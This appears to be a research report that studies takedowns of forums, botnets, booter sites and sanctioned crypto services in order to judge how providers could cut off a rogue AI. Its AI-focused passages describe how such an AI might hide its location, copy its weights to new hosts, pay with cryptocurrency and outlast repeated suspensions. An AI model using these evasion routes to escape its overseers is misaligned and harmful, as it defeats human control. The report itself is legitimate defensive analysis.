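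The forum lost a larger share of its casual users than of its most active ones. About 9% of users had written 80% of the posts, and 49% of this core group posted again after 3 September. Only 13% of the others did, so the study reports that 87% of casual users left. The 87% figure probably exaggerates the cutoff's effect. The comparison appears to include everyone who had posted since 2013, because its 57,589 earlier users and 1,571 new names add up exactly to the 59,160 people who had posted in that time. Many of the casual users had surely stopped posting years before Cloudflare acted. The halving of posts is a safer measure, although the study also mentions a fall of only about 30% in the number of users.

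### Who rebuilds the service

Vu, Hutchings and Anderson conclude that even a series of court orders against suppliers is unlikely to work well unless the people who maintain the site are arrested, bound by an injunction or deterred. Kiwi Farms' owner was technically skilled, and each time a supplier left, he looked for another or built a replacement himself. He eventually hosted the forum at a company he had founded. He had also denounced members' crimes, which made prosecution harder.

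The campaigners tired before he did. They posted nearly 900 tweets on 25 August, fewer than 100 a day a few weeks later, and almost none after another two weeks. The activist who had started the campaign declared the forum dead and moved on. The researchers expect that court orders would have been even slower, because a government agency would have to study the effect of each one before asking for the next, which could stretch the cycle from hours to months.

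This conclusion rests on one forum and a comparison with earlier cases, since the researchers had no similar site whose owner had been stopped from running it. Their counterexample, the drug market Silk Road, only partly supports it. The FBI shut the market down and its operator went to prison, but the trade split among several smaller markets. Removing the maintainer seems to be a good way to end a particular site, but not the activity it hosted.

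Suppliers may also be less willing to act when there are few of them. In May 2023 Harica, a Greek company, announced that it would revoke the certificates for Kiwi Farms' address on the dark web, which visitors reach through special software. It gave the forum three days to find another supplier, but postponed the decision after someone pointed out that only two companies in the world issued such certificates. In the probability model, defenders have the best chance of cutting off an AI at a layer with two suppliers, but Harica hesitated because its refusal would have been so effective. Cloudflare was reluctant at first for a similar reason. It carries so much of the internet's traffic that it feared setting a precedent. A company would probably worry less about cutting off an AI, which can't claim to be a customer exercising free speech, but it might still worry about becoming the authority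 that decides who may use the internet.

The halving was also temporary. Kiwi Farms regained its earlier level of activity after the study period, then moved mainly to the dark web between May and July 2023. According to its owner, no Tier-1 network was still blocking the forum by 14 January 2023, less than three months after Zayo acted. Yen (2025), in *Cutting a Hydra's Head*, found it running on both the ordinary internet and the dark web in December 2025. It had stayed up on 18 November 2025, when a failure at Cloudflare disrupted X, ChatGPT and many other sites. Yen thinks that the owner's new system is fragile in other ways and that most sites would lack the skill or determination to copy him.

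Kiwi Farms and another forum, 4chan, sued Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, in an American court in August 2025, according to Court Watch's *4chan and Kiwi Farms sue the UK over its age verification law*. Ofcom had suspended its inquiry into Kiwi Farms after the site blocked British visitors, according to Katten's *Dear Ofcom, your case is legally void*. In early 2026, Ofcom was still answering public requests for information about the lawsuit.

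### Which loss mattered most

| | WikiLeaks | Parler | Kiwi Farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest complete outage | Several hours | Five weeks | About a week, twice |
| Most damaging withdrawal | Payments | Hosting, after the app stores | Attack protection and network routing |
| Main replacement | A Swiss address and volunteers' copies | A smaller host | The owner's own company |
| Later loss | 95% of revenue, by its own account | Possibly its best chance to grow | Half its activity for some months |

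No one service was decisive in all three cases. WikiLeaks and Kiwi Farms both lost access to the card networks and PayPal. This badly hurt WikiLeaks, which paid for its work with small donations from strangers, but Kiwi Farms kept going for six years after the payment companies left. An AI that rents expensive processors by the hour would have large, constant bills, so it is probably closer to WikiLeaks in this respect.

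The number of willing suppliers explains the outcomes better than the type of service does. Plenty of hosts would take WikiLeaks' documents, but very few would take Parler, at least in January 2021. Kiwi Farms could find a host but ran out of companies that would shield it from attacks. Timing probably mattered as well. Nearly all of Parler's suppliers left within a few days, and it was down for five weeks. Kiwi Farms' suppliers left one after another over seven weeks, which gave its owner time to deal with most of the departures in turn.

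Size seems to have hurt Parler. It had around 2.3 million daily users, so a host would have needed a lot of capacity. Yet its software was ready, according to its chief executive, John Matze, and the company that finally hosted it could not run it well. Parler was also the least able of the three to survive poor service. Matze swore in *Declaration of John Matze Jr. In Support* (2021) that all of its income came from advertising, and a site that was slow, closed to new users and absent from phones could hardly earn enough to keep going. WikiLeaks' readers, by contrast, needed only one working copy, and the most committed members of Kiwi Farms were willing to follow it to new addresses.

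These three cases can't separate size from tolerance for poor service as explanations, because the largest site also needed the best service. But tolerance for poor service explains why Parler was still in trouble after it had found a host, and size doesn't.

### What an AI would need instead

A public website needs an address that people can find. Kiwi Farms' operators posted 107 announcements on Telegram during the dispute, mostly about when and where members could reach the forum. Campaigners and suppliers could read them too, so they could target each new address. The forum also needed protection from attacks because its address was public. A rogue AI that only makes outgoing connections can keep its location secret, so losing the layer whose withdrawal hurt Kiwi Farms most would hardly matter to it.

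This makes the AI harder to cut off than any of the three sites. Companies argued for days about whether to drop the sites, but nobody had to search for them. Companies might easily decide to drop an AI but need a long time to find it. The AI would have less of an advantage if it sold services to the public or its copies had to meet at a known address.

An AI's need for computing power, however, could make it easier to cut off than a forum. In October 2022 Kiwi Farms' owner moved about seven terabytes of content, several times the size of the best open-weight models. But a forum mostly stores and sends pages, which ordinary servers do well. An AI has to run its whole model for every step it takes, and small companies that accept customers others have rejected may not rent out the specialised servers a frontier model needs. SkySilk's difficulties with Parler suggest how an AI could find a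 willing supplier and still not get what it needs.

An AI could survive slow service that would ruin a business like Parler, because it has no audience to lose. It might run at a tenth of its normal speed, or wait. But running slowly would reduce its income, and it would still need enough to pay for its machines.

An AI would also be its own maintainer. When Kiwi Farms had no posts for a week, its owner was still working to restore it. If providers suspended every running copy of an AI, they would stop the maintainer too, which the companies that cut off Kiwi Farms never managed to do. But a single surviving copy could restore the system, and so could a human helper who had the weights. Advance notice would make either more likely. AWS gave Parler more than a day, which is probably far longer than an AI would need to copy its weights to another provider.

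## Measured takedowns of botnets and criminal hosting

Criminal networks resemble a rogue AI more than a forum does in some ways, because they run largely by themselves, hide from the authorities and have to earn the money that keeps them going. Many are botnets, networks of infected computers that a criminal controls, usually through a few control servers. Criminals often rent these servers from "bulletproof" hosts, companies that ignore complaints about their customers. Researchers have measured several of these networks before and after a takedown.

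### McColo, 2008

McColo was a hosting company in California that housed the control servers of six major botnets. Years of complaints about it had achieved nothing, but on 11 November 2008 its two network operators, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, disconnected it after seeing evidence from a Washington Post investigation. The infected computers lost contact with those servers, and spam fell immediately.

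Google (2009) measured a 70% drop in spam. The anti-spam organisation Spamhaus saw a drop of about 60% but noted in *Another one bytes the dust* that other reports ranged from 5% to 90%. The lowest figures probably came from companies that counted only mail that had passed their filters, which already stopped most botnet spam.

*How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) compared the mail arriving at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers before and after McColo's disconnection. Spam clearly fell, and spam sent to nonexistent addresses dropped from as many as 900,000 messages a day to about 50,000. The study had no comparison group, but the change was so abrupt that another cause is unlikely.

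McColo found a new connection on 15 November through a reseller of the network operator Telia, and its botnets started sending spam again. Telia cut it off within hours. In terms of the probability model, McColo's internet connection was a layer in which two suppliers cut it off together and a third did so a few days later.

Spam began to rise again after two weeks and took four months to recover fully, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). Some of the control servers moved to Russia. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) suggested that spammers might be building sturdier botnets, or running them below capacity to avoid drawing attention to a new host. If so, the disconnection made spammers more cautious even after it had stopped reducing the total volume of spam.

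Later disconnections achieved less. Spam recovered in under a month after the host 3FN went down in 2009, and in two days after Real Host did, according to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010). Security companies and governments then attacked several botnets directly, but spam held fairly steady, apparently because spammers bought or rented other botnets. Google was selling spam filters at the time, so it had a commercial reason to stress that spam would return, but its figures for McColo agree with those from other sources.

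### DDoS-for-hire sites, 2018 to 2023

Booters are websites that sell DDoS attacks, often for $10 to $20 a month. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) counted attacks with honeypots, decoy machines that attackers try to misuse. They fitted a statistical model to the weekly totals from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for a rising trend and the seasons, and measured how far attacks fell below the model's prediction.

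In December 2018 the FBI arrested three booter operators and seized 15 domain names, which took seven working services offline. Attacks ran about 32% below the expected number for ten weeks (the model's coefficient was −0.393 on a logarithmic scale, and e^−0.393 is about 0.68). In April 2018 police had seized the domain of Webstresser, then the largest booter, and arrested its alleged administrators, but attacks fell by only 21% for three weeks.

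Collier and colleagues first looked for periods when attacks fell unusually low, then matched them with known events. With this method, they could attribute a fall to the police when it had some other cause, and they are cautious about causation. The differences between countries make it more plausible that police operations had a real effect. After the Webstresser operation, for example, attacks fell in the United States and Germany but more than doubled in the Netherlands, presumably in revenge against the Dutch police who had led it.

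The December 2018 operation closed two of the three largest booters (services that sell DDoS attacks), and the third ended up with about 60% of the market. Overall growth resumed only in March 2019, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name. Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues (2019) found in *DDoS Hide & Seek* that another seized booter returned much faster. It had a spare domain, registered six months earlier, which was among the world's million most popular sites three days after the seizure.

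A larger operation began on 14 December 2022, when the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then working. Police arrested six people in the United States and one in Britain. A second wave, in May 2023, took 13 domains from 11 booters, nine of which had already lost a domain in the first. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) followed every seized booter and measured attacks using two honeypot networks, alerts from the security company NETSCOUT, and booters' own published totals.

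The first wave of takedowns reduced attacks by 20–40%, for at most about six weeks. This may overstate the effect, because two of the four sources also showed a significant fall around Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. The second wave had no statistically significant effect in any of the four sources.

Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 23 never returned, and the other 25 came back after a median of 19 hours. All 11 booters in the second wave returned, after a median of 42 hours. But the new domains from the first wave attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones had, and those from the second wave attracted hardly any. Attacks recovered mainly because new, small booters opened.

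As with Parler, the takedown did more against particular services than against the activity as a whole. Nearly half the booters in the first wave disappeared, which is a much greater success than one would infer from the total number of attacks. Stopping a particular target would probably be enough with a rogue AI, because another criminal's fraud business doesn't replace an AI that providers have shut down, even if it takes over the same victims.

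An AI might still resemble the 25 that came back more than the 23 that didn't. Some of the operators who quit had decided the business was too risky, and one looked for freelance programming work. An AI that needs its services to survive may have no such alternative. The seizures also took domain names, which a rogue AI may not need, so the 19-hour median is a poor guide to how soon it could replace a server and reload its weights.

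### Emotet, 2021

Emotet was a botnet that spread through email and sold access to infected computers to other criminals, including ransomware gangs. In January 2021, police forces from eight countries seized control of its servers, according to Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken*. They also arrested two people suspected of playing key roles in running it. On 25 April, German authorities led an operation that removed the malware from the infected computers, according to NetSec.News. Emotet's operators had therefore lost both their control servers and the infected computers that might have reconnected to new servers.

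Emotet was inactive for about ten months, the longest absence after any takedown discussed here. Then, in mid-November 2021, computers infected by another botnet, Trickbot, began to install it. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point note that Trickbot had survived a serious attempt to disrupt it in October 2020. The security company AdvIntel thought that the operators of Conti, a ransomware group that had used Emotet, played a large part in its return.

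Estimates of how far Emotet recovered differ. Soon after it returned, Check Point saw at least half the activity of January 2021, according to The Cyber Post. *Emotet Redux* (2022), by Black Lotus Labs at the network company Lumen, describes a much smaller botnet, with about 130,000 infected computers between November 2021 and early March 2022, compared with more than 1.6 million before the takedown. The earlier total covers a longer period, so daily figures are a fairer comparison. Emotet had about 40,000 active machines a day in 2019, but only about 6,400 when Black Lotus Labs finished the report, after a sudden drop in March.

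The two companies were probably measuring different things, since a small botnet can send a lot of spam. Emotet restored its control servers in November, but the number of infected computers didn't grow substantially until mid-January. An AI might face a similar delay between finding a new host and regaining its former computing power.

### Lumma Stealer and Operation Endgame

Lumma Stealer is malware that steals passwords and other data, and its developers rent it to criminals. Microsoft led an international takedown of Lumma in May 2025. Trend Micro found that the number of its customers' accounts targeted by Lumma dipped only slightly in May and returned to its usual level during June and July. According to SecurityWeek, Lumma's developer claimed that the authorities couldn't seize one server because it was in a country where they had no access. Hundreds of new control addresses appeared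 within weeks.

CyberInsider reports that the operators quickly moved to bulletproof hosting. They also relied less on Cloudflare, which had hidden the location of many of their servers. They seem to have found a supplier that never acts against them, which was the worst case for defenders in the probability model.

Lumma had recovered in the summer, but it was disrupted more severely in autumn 2025, when someone published the identities of its alleged core members. Trend Micro saw a marked decline in Lumma's activity as many customers moved to two rival products, Vidar and StealC. Activity began to rise again in the week of 20 October.

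StealC later became a target of Operation Endgame, an international police campaign against malware, which started in 2024. Centrum.cz's *Operace Endgame rozbila zázemí tří malwarů, které kradly hesla nepozorovaně* compares the campaign's main waves. The first took down more than 100 servers. The second, in May 2025, took down about 300 servers and 650 domains and led to 20 international arrest warrants. The June 2026 wave disabled 326 servers and 142 domains, but the authorities announced no arrests.

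DanaBot, one of the malware networks that police dismantled in May 2025, was back by November with new control servers reached through the anonymity network Tor, according to ThaiCERT's *DanaBot Resurfaces After Six-Month Hiatus Despite Major Takedown Operation* (2025). Microsoft linked StealC and a companion program, Amadey, to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Law enforcement hits StealC and Amadey malware networks* (2026), but there is no good measure of how far StealC infections fell after the June takedown. Police took another 102 StealC servers in November, according to Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026). The operators may have set up these servers after June, or police may have missed them then.

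| Takedown | What researchers measured | Fall | Recovery | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, November 2008 | Spam before and after | 60–70% | Four months | None reported |
| Webstresser, April 2018 | Attacks against a modelled trend | 21% | Three weeks | Alleged administrators |
| 15 booter domains, December 2018 | Attacks against a modelled trend | 32% | Ten weeks | Three |
| Emotet, January 2021 | Infected computers and botnet activity | Offline | Returned after ten months, at first much smaller by machine count | Two |
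| 49 booter domains, December 2022 | Four separate counts of attacks | 20–40% | Six weeks at most | Seven |
| 13 booter domains, May 2023 | Four separate counts of attacks | None detectable | Sites back after a median of 42 hours | None reported |
| Lumma, May 2025 | Accounts targeted at one company's customers | Slight | One to two months | None reported |
| DanaBot, May 2025 | Sightings of new activity | No figure | Returned after six months | Warrants in the same wave |
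| StealC, June 2026 | Servers that police took | No figure | 102 more servers found by November | None announced |

### What makes the effect last

Takedowns with arrests did not clearly have longer effects than those without. Those with arrests reduced activity for three, six and ten weeks, and in Emotet's case for ten months. With no reported arrests, the McColo takedown reduced activity for four months and the Lumma takedown for no more than two. Custody prevents an operator from restarting immediately, but Collier and colleagues leave open whether arrests are essential to a takedown's effect.

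This comparison isn't a fair test of arresting everyone who could rebuild a service. The seven arrests in December 2022 left most operators of the 48 booters free, and someone was still able to restart Emotet. These results are consistent with the Kiwi Farms researchers' expectation that a site would return if its maintainer stayed free.

Seizing control servers seems to help most when the authorities also remove whatever would let the operators rebuild. McColo's botnets lost their controllers but kept their infected computers, which started sending spam again within hours of reconnection. Emotet lost both and stayed inactive far longer, though it is the only such case and the clean-up may not be the reason. Removing the means to rebuild would also make sense against an AI, because closing its server accounts would achieve less if it could still reach stored copies of its weights.

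Disconnecting one host, McColo, silenced six botnets because they depended on control servers. Independent AI copies that hold their own weights would not share this weakness, since they don't need orders from a central server. They would be more like Sality, a botnet whose infected machines communicated directly with one another. Europol had supported work against Sality since 2017, but the authorities disrupted it only on 31 August 2026, according to *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (The Brussels Times, 2026). Agents that rely on a developer's model are closer to the McColo botnets, because the developer can stop them all at once.

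Repeated takedowns have worked poorly so far. The effect on spam lasted four months after the first of three disconnections but only two days after the third, and the second wave against booters achieved little. The later targets may simply have been smaller, as the second wave seized 13 domains, compared with 49 in the first. But operators also learned. Between the two waves, the share of seized booter domains registered in the United States fell from 88% to 69%, and the median time between registering a replacement domain and opening the new site fell from eight hours to two. The numbers were too small for a reliable statistical test.

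The first wave had also driven out the less committed operators, so those left for the second were the most likely to return. Similarly, if defenders suspended rogue AIs one at a time, the copies best at finding new suppliers could survive each round.

In October 2016 HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed the section where booters advertised. Attacks fell by 30% for 13 weeks, one of the longest effects in *Booting the Booters*, although no servers were taken away. Later, British police bought Google adverts warning people who searched for booters that DDoS attacks were illegal, and attacks on Britain stopped growing for seven or eight months while they rose elsewhere. Both measures put off customers, many of them probably teenagers. Takedowns that work partly through fear or inconvenience might be less effective against an AI that sells nothing to the public.

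### The takedowns nobody measured

All these results come from publicised takedowns, and police tend to choose services they can reach. In December 2022, for example, they left one booter to its local police because its hosting and domain were both outside the United States. Action against a network hosted mostly in uncooperative countries may therefore have smaller effects than those measured here.

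Publicity probably also creates a bias in the other direction. Security companies write more about botnets that return than about those that disappear for good, because a revived threat is news and their customers need protection from it. Vu and colleagues largely avoided this problem by following every seized booter, and could therefore count the 23 that never came back. If they had studied only the booters that returned, the median recovery time would still have been 19 hours, but the takedown would have seemed to stop none of them.

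These studies don't cover quiet suspensions. A cloud company that closes a criminal's account on the first day seldom announces it, and no researcher measures the crime this prevents. McColo, Emotet and Lumma were all large and well established when their suppliers or the authorities acted against them. Providers would hope to catch a rogue AI much earlier, while it had one or two accounts and no spare suppliers, but the studies contain almost no evidence about networks that young.

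## Payment blocks and sanctions enforcement

Most of the criminals in these takedowns could replace a lost server because they still had money to rent another. Payment companies can cut off access to that money by closing accounts. Governments can make them do so with a sanctions designation, which forbids everyone under the government's jurisdiction to deal with a named party.

### Who can stop a payment

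A card payment to an online shop passes through two banks. The shop sends the card details to its own bank, called the acquiring bank, which uses the Visa or Mastercard network to ask the customer's bank for approval. The customer's bank can decline the charge, and the acquiring bank can close the shop's account. The network can fine the acquiring bank for serving the shop or, in the worst case, bar it from opening accounts for any shop.

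Exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money can intervene, and so can some issuers. The issuer of a stablecoin, a token whose value follows an ordinary currency, can often freeze the tokens at a particular address. Tether, which issues the dollar-linked stablecoin USDT, froze wallets belonging to the Russian exchange Garantex in March 2025, ForkLog reported. Bitcoin has no issuer, so nobody can freeze the coins at an address in this way.

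A rogue AI could be the seller or the buyer in a card payment. If it sells to the public, it needs an acquiring bank to accept card payments, or a platform that has one. If it only buys server time, it needs a card, and the cloud company is the one that uses an acquiring bank. The best research on payment blocks is about sellers.

### Test purchases from spam shops

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, traced everything a spam business needed to make a sale. Between August and October 2010, they collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam feeds. They identified the sales organisations, known as affiliate programs, that ran the shops behind these addresses, then attempted 120 purchases. The 76 purchases that the card system authorised involved only 13 acquiring banks.

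Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for more than 95% of the drugs, replica goods and software that the spam advertised. This figure is weighted by the amount of spam that promoted each shop, and it assumes that all the shops in a program used the same bank. Test purchases confirmed that assumption, with two exceptions.

Other layers were concentrated too. One Russian registrar, NauNet, had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains. But a new domain could cost less than a dollar, and a server at a host that ignored complaints could cost as little as $30 a month. Opening an account to accept card payments took days or weeks, and the researchers couldn't find even a middleman who would do it in under five days. They kept buying for another four months, during which many programs changed banks, but only one of the banks was new to the study.

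Thousands of banks could have processed these sales, but very few were willing. *Priceless*, a later study by some of the same researchers, explains why. If a shop disappears and its customers demand refunds, the acquiring bank has to pay them. A bank that accepts a risky shop therefore charges high fees and commonly holds back 10% of the shop's revenue for three to six months. A host that sells server time in advance takes no comparable risk, so it has less reason to ask who the customer is.

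This is why the finding carries over poorly to an AI that only spends money. The researchers' card issuer let them create a new prepaid Visa card for each purchase, so having a card is evidently much easier than having a shop that accepts cards. Shops can block an issuer, because the first six digits of a card number identify it, and some blocked the researchers this way. But a cloud company that did this would also turn away every honest customer with a card from that issuer.

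### What happened when the accounts closed

Levchenko and colleagues could only predict that closing merchant accounts would hurt the spam business. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues could test the prediction in *Priceless* (2012) because owners of drug and software brands had started complaining to the card networks about particular accounts. The researchers followed 25 pharmacy programs and 15 sellers of counterfeit software over two years, made 429 successful purchases, and obtained the dates of about 170 complaints.

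An account usually fell out of use within 30 days of a complaint. The researchers then checked whether the next purchase from the same program succeeded and which bank it went through. For comparison, they did the same for accounts that had disappeared without a complaint.

| Next purchase after an account disappeared | Pharmacies, no complaint | Pharmacies, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
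|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded at the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Succeeded at a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No later purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |
| Number of accounts | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |

Complaints clearly drove sellers from their banks. On these figures, they did not make pharmacies any more likely to stop selling. Software sellers were about twice as likely to stop, but that result depends on only 16 accounts. The table understates the damage, because a program that lost three accounts and then closed would count as two moves and one stop.

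Messages from people in the trade at the time suggest that the software business did collapse. In November 2011 a large software manufacturer began to complain about every program that sold its products and every new account those programs opened. One program told its salespeople that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing until it found another. Soon afterwards a Russian-language forum user wrote that "All OEM affiliate programs have closed" (OEM is the trade's name for this software). McCoy and colleagues think the campaign worked because the manufacturer kept complaining. Even banks that specialised in risky customers did not want one who was certain to bring more complaints.

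However, two programs removed the manufacturer's products but kept selling counterfeits of other brands, and their banks kept serving them. Only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits of that brand, and the other owners had not joined in.

The pharmacies faced less thorough complaints and had a larger, more profitable market to defend. Some began asking new customers for identity documents, partly to keep out investigators making test purchases. This lost them real customers, and one salesman reported that only about 10% of his orders were going through. McCoy (2016) described payment processors that shared blacklists of suspected test buyers, so efforts to evade test purchases were still going on four years after the study.

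Stefan Savage, who co-wrote both studies, told Krebs on Security in 2012 that this kind of action doesn't need a judge or a police officer. A test purchase costs a few tens of dollars and reveals the seller's bank. The same method would be useful against an AI that sold goods or services by card. Taking a month from complaint to closure worked against shops that needed weeks to find a new bank, but it would be far too slow against an AI that could get a new account in a day.

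The same informality has a drawback. *Revenue Chokepoints*, a book chapter on payment companies that stop serving counterfeiters, stresses that Visa, MasterCard and PayPal are hard to replace, as WikiLeaks had discovered. It warns that these companies have wide latitude to decide what is inappropriate and may cut off lawful sites as well.

### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts, programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that thousands of computers maintain together. Users deposit a fixed amount of cryptocurrency into a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a different address. If the pool holds many other deposits, an observer can't easily tell which one a withdrawal came from. No bank handled these transfers, so there was none to ask to block them. The developers couldn't switch the contracts off either, because in 2020 they gave up their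 ability to change them.

On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, sanctioned Tornado Cash, saying that people had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that average weekly deposits then fell from 1,184 to 307 and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341, a combined drop of 72%. Use was still depressed when the data ended in December 2023. The study had no similar service for comparison, and cryptocurrency markets were weak in 2022 anyway, but the drop was sudden and came right after the announcement.

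After the sanctions, users at first withdrew a lot of money from Tornado Cash's pools, but deposits then built up again, and every pool except the one for the largest deposits ended up holding more on average than before. Far fewer people were using Tornado Cash, but it still worked for those who did. The sanctions did not legally bind most foreigners, so its use would not have fallen to zero even if everyone they did bind had complied.

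The contracts ran as before, so the drop must have come from users and the companies around them. The main Tornado Cash websites went offline, and some exchanges began to block transactions with the sanctioned addresses. Losing the websites would probably hinder an AI less than a human user, since they are only a convenient way to reach the contracts. The exchanges' blocks would matter more, because an AI couldn't pay for servers with coins that nobody will accept. With fewer other users, the AI would also find it harder to hide its transactions among theirs.

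Brownworth and colleagues also asked whether the people who process Ethereum transactions would refuse those involving Tornado Cash. Specialists called builders assemble transactions into blocks, which then join the ledger, and 12 builders produced about 79% of the blocks in the study. As a group, the builders did not refuse, and the share of blocks with Tornado Cash transactions generally rose after the designation. Earlier research had found that the sanctions delayed these transactions only by seconds.

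A year later, in August 2023, a US court ruled in OFAC's favour, and some large builders stopped including the transactions. Two builders then produced more than half of the blocks that still contained them. These blocks paid lower fees than others, so the study concludes that the two builders acted on principle rather than for money. A system designed to have no chokepoint had come to depend heavily on two builders, although any other builder could have replaced them.

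The Fifth Circuit appeals court took the opposite view in November 2024, ruling in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that contracts which nobody can own, control or change are not property. OFAC had therefore exceeded its power to block property, the court held. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its list in March 2025. The Fed's figures end before either event, so they measure the sanctions' effect while most companies still had to treat them as valid.

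### Garantex and its successor

Garantex, unlike Tornado Cash, was an ordinary company with owners, offices and customers. The United States sanctioned the Moscow-based exchange in April 2022, but it kept trading for almost three more years. During that time, according to TRM Labs' *Garantex, Grinex, and the A7A5 Token*, it accounted for more than 70% of the cryptocurrency moving to and from sanctioned parties and places. TRM sells cryptocurrency-tracing tools, as do Global Ledger and Elliptic, both cited below, so all three have an interest in showing that such flows are large.

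In March 2025 an international operation seized the website of the cryptocurrency exchange Garantex and froze more than $26 million. Garantex had processed at least $96 billion since 2019, according to Willkie's *DOJ announces the seizure of domains associated with cryptocurrency exchange Garantex* (2025). Global Ledger put its 2024 turnover at $14.5 billion, or about $40 million a day, so the frozen funds amounted to less than an average day's turnover.

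Garantex's replacement, an exchange called Grinex, had been registered in Kyrgyzstan in December 2024, before the seizure. In January, money had begun moving from Garantex's wallets into A7A5, a new rouble-backed stablecoin. Within days of the seizure, Telegram channels linked to Garantex were advertising Grinex to its customers. By 20 March, two weeks after the seizure, Grinex had processed 41.7 million USDT, roughly what Garantex used to handle in a day.

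By May, less than two months later, Grinex had received more than $1.2 billion in USDT and sent out about as much, according to Global Ledger. Together, that is at least $40 million a day, close to Garantex's old rate. Some of this may not have been real business, because Global Ledger also found wash trading around A7A5, in which traders deal with themselves to fake activity. Even so, Grinex had recovered much faster than Emotet did after police removed its servers.

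The freeze did not drive customers away either. Grinex credited them with A7A5 tokens equal to the balances they had lost. Old Vector, a Kyrgyz company in the same network, issued these tokens and was much less likely than Tether to help American investigators. An issuer's power to freeze a stablecoin is therefore useful against people who need that particular stablecoin or have no friendlier issuer to switch to.

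Britain sanctioned A7, the Russian payments company behind the token, in May 2025, and the European Union followed in July (The Hacker News, 2025). In August the United States sanctioned Garantex's successor, Grinex, along with Old Vector and several of the people involved, and offered $5 million for information leading to the arrest of one Garantex administrator (ICIJ, 2025). Grinex had been trading for five months when the United States sanctioned it.

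Grinex kept operating for eight more months, then suspended operations in April 2026 after a theft of about $13.7 million, according to The Hacker News (2026). Sanctions had not closed it, though they may have left it too weak to absorb the loss. Other exchanges helped keep it in business. Elliptic found more than $72 million in direct transactions between Grinex and Rapira, an exchange incorporated in Georgia with an office in Moscow. By May 2025, Global Ledger had identified 180 exchanges that had dealt with Grinex's wallets, directly or through intermediaries.

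Such exchanges also survived outside Russia. Iran had been under American sanctions for decades when the U.S. Department of the Treasury said, in *Treasury Sanctions Crypto Exchanges Funding Iran's IRGC and Enabling Illicit Finance*, that the Iranian government relied on digital asset exchanges to launder billions of dollars.

Garantex had advantages that a rogue AI would probably lack, including a base in a country unwilling to enforce American sanctions. But an AI would only need to become a customer of such an exchange, not run one.

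### When sanctions reach software and email

Sanctions can also cut off cloud services directly. In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. In May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled his email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court, but it acknowledged the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official and said it had been in contact with the court throughout. In both versions Khan lost his email account and the court kept its others, but Microsoft did not publicly explain who had decided to disconnect him.

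On 18 July 2025, the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner about 49% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Four days later, Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services. Nayara argued in the Delhi High Court that neither American nor Indian law required the cutoff, which had locked it out of its own data and software it had paid for. Microsoft restored the services on 30 July and said it was discussing continuity of service with the EU. It never fully explained the suspension in public. Its European subsidiaries must obey EU sanctions, so it faced legal risk even if Nayara was right about American and Indian law.

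Providers often go further than sanctions require, because the penalty for serving a sanctioned party is usually much worse than losing one customer. After the action against Garantex, the head of the exchange OKX announced that OKX would block accounts that had interacted with Garantex, according to The Defiant's *NY Fed Report Shows Mixed Impact of Tornado Cash Sanctions*. Many of those account holders were presumably not on any sanctions list.

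This caution would help defenders against a rogue AI only if a government could name a target, and it would have little to put on a sanctions list if the AI held accounts under invented names. OFAC can list cryptocurrency addresses, as it did with Tornado Cash, but an AI could create new addresses much faster than OFAC could list them. A company that knowingly served the AI would be easier to name, and naming it might frighten other companies into checking their customers more carefully.

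Nayara got its services back after eight days, perhaps partly because it could go to court. If overcautious providers mistook a company for an AI's front, that company might need to be able to go to court too.

### Whether an AI would ever need a bank

An AI could in principle earn cryptocurrency and pay for servers with it without a bank account, since some small hosts and markets for rented processors accept it. Large cloud companies generally want a card or an invoice paid through a bank. Buying new servers from a manufacturer or contracting for space and electricity in a commercial data centre would also generally require a bank. An AI limited to cryptocurrency could therefore run, but would have fewer suppliers and might have trouble finding the linked servers that a large model needs.

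Even if the AI doesn't need ordinary money, its host does, to pay for electricity and staff. The host or someone it pays will therefore eventually sell the coins at an exchange. Exchanges and banks could then press the host to drop the AI, much as Visa put pressure on spam shops through their acquiring banks, but only if they could tell which coins came from the AI.

The size of an AI's payments alone would not reveal it. If an AI ran on two servers with eight processors each, and each processor cost $2 an hour, its bill would be about $23,000 a month. The exchange Grinex took in more than $1.2 billion in less than two months. If all of the AI's money had passed through Grinex in that time, it would have made up about one dollar in every 26,000.

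Investigators would have a much better chance of tracing a misaligned AI's cryptocurrency if they knew one of its wallet addresses, perhaps from a company that had paid it for work or a host that had closed its account. Anyone can then follow the coins on the public ledger, at least until they enter a mixing service like Tornado Cash or an exchange that won't share its records. If the AI held a stablecoin, the issuer could freeze the balance at once, but this would prevent the next payment, which might have led investigators to another server.

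## How well identity checks keep out false customers

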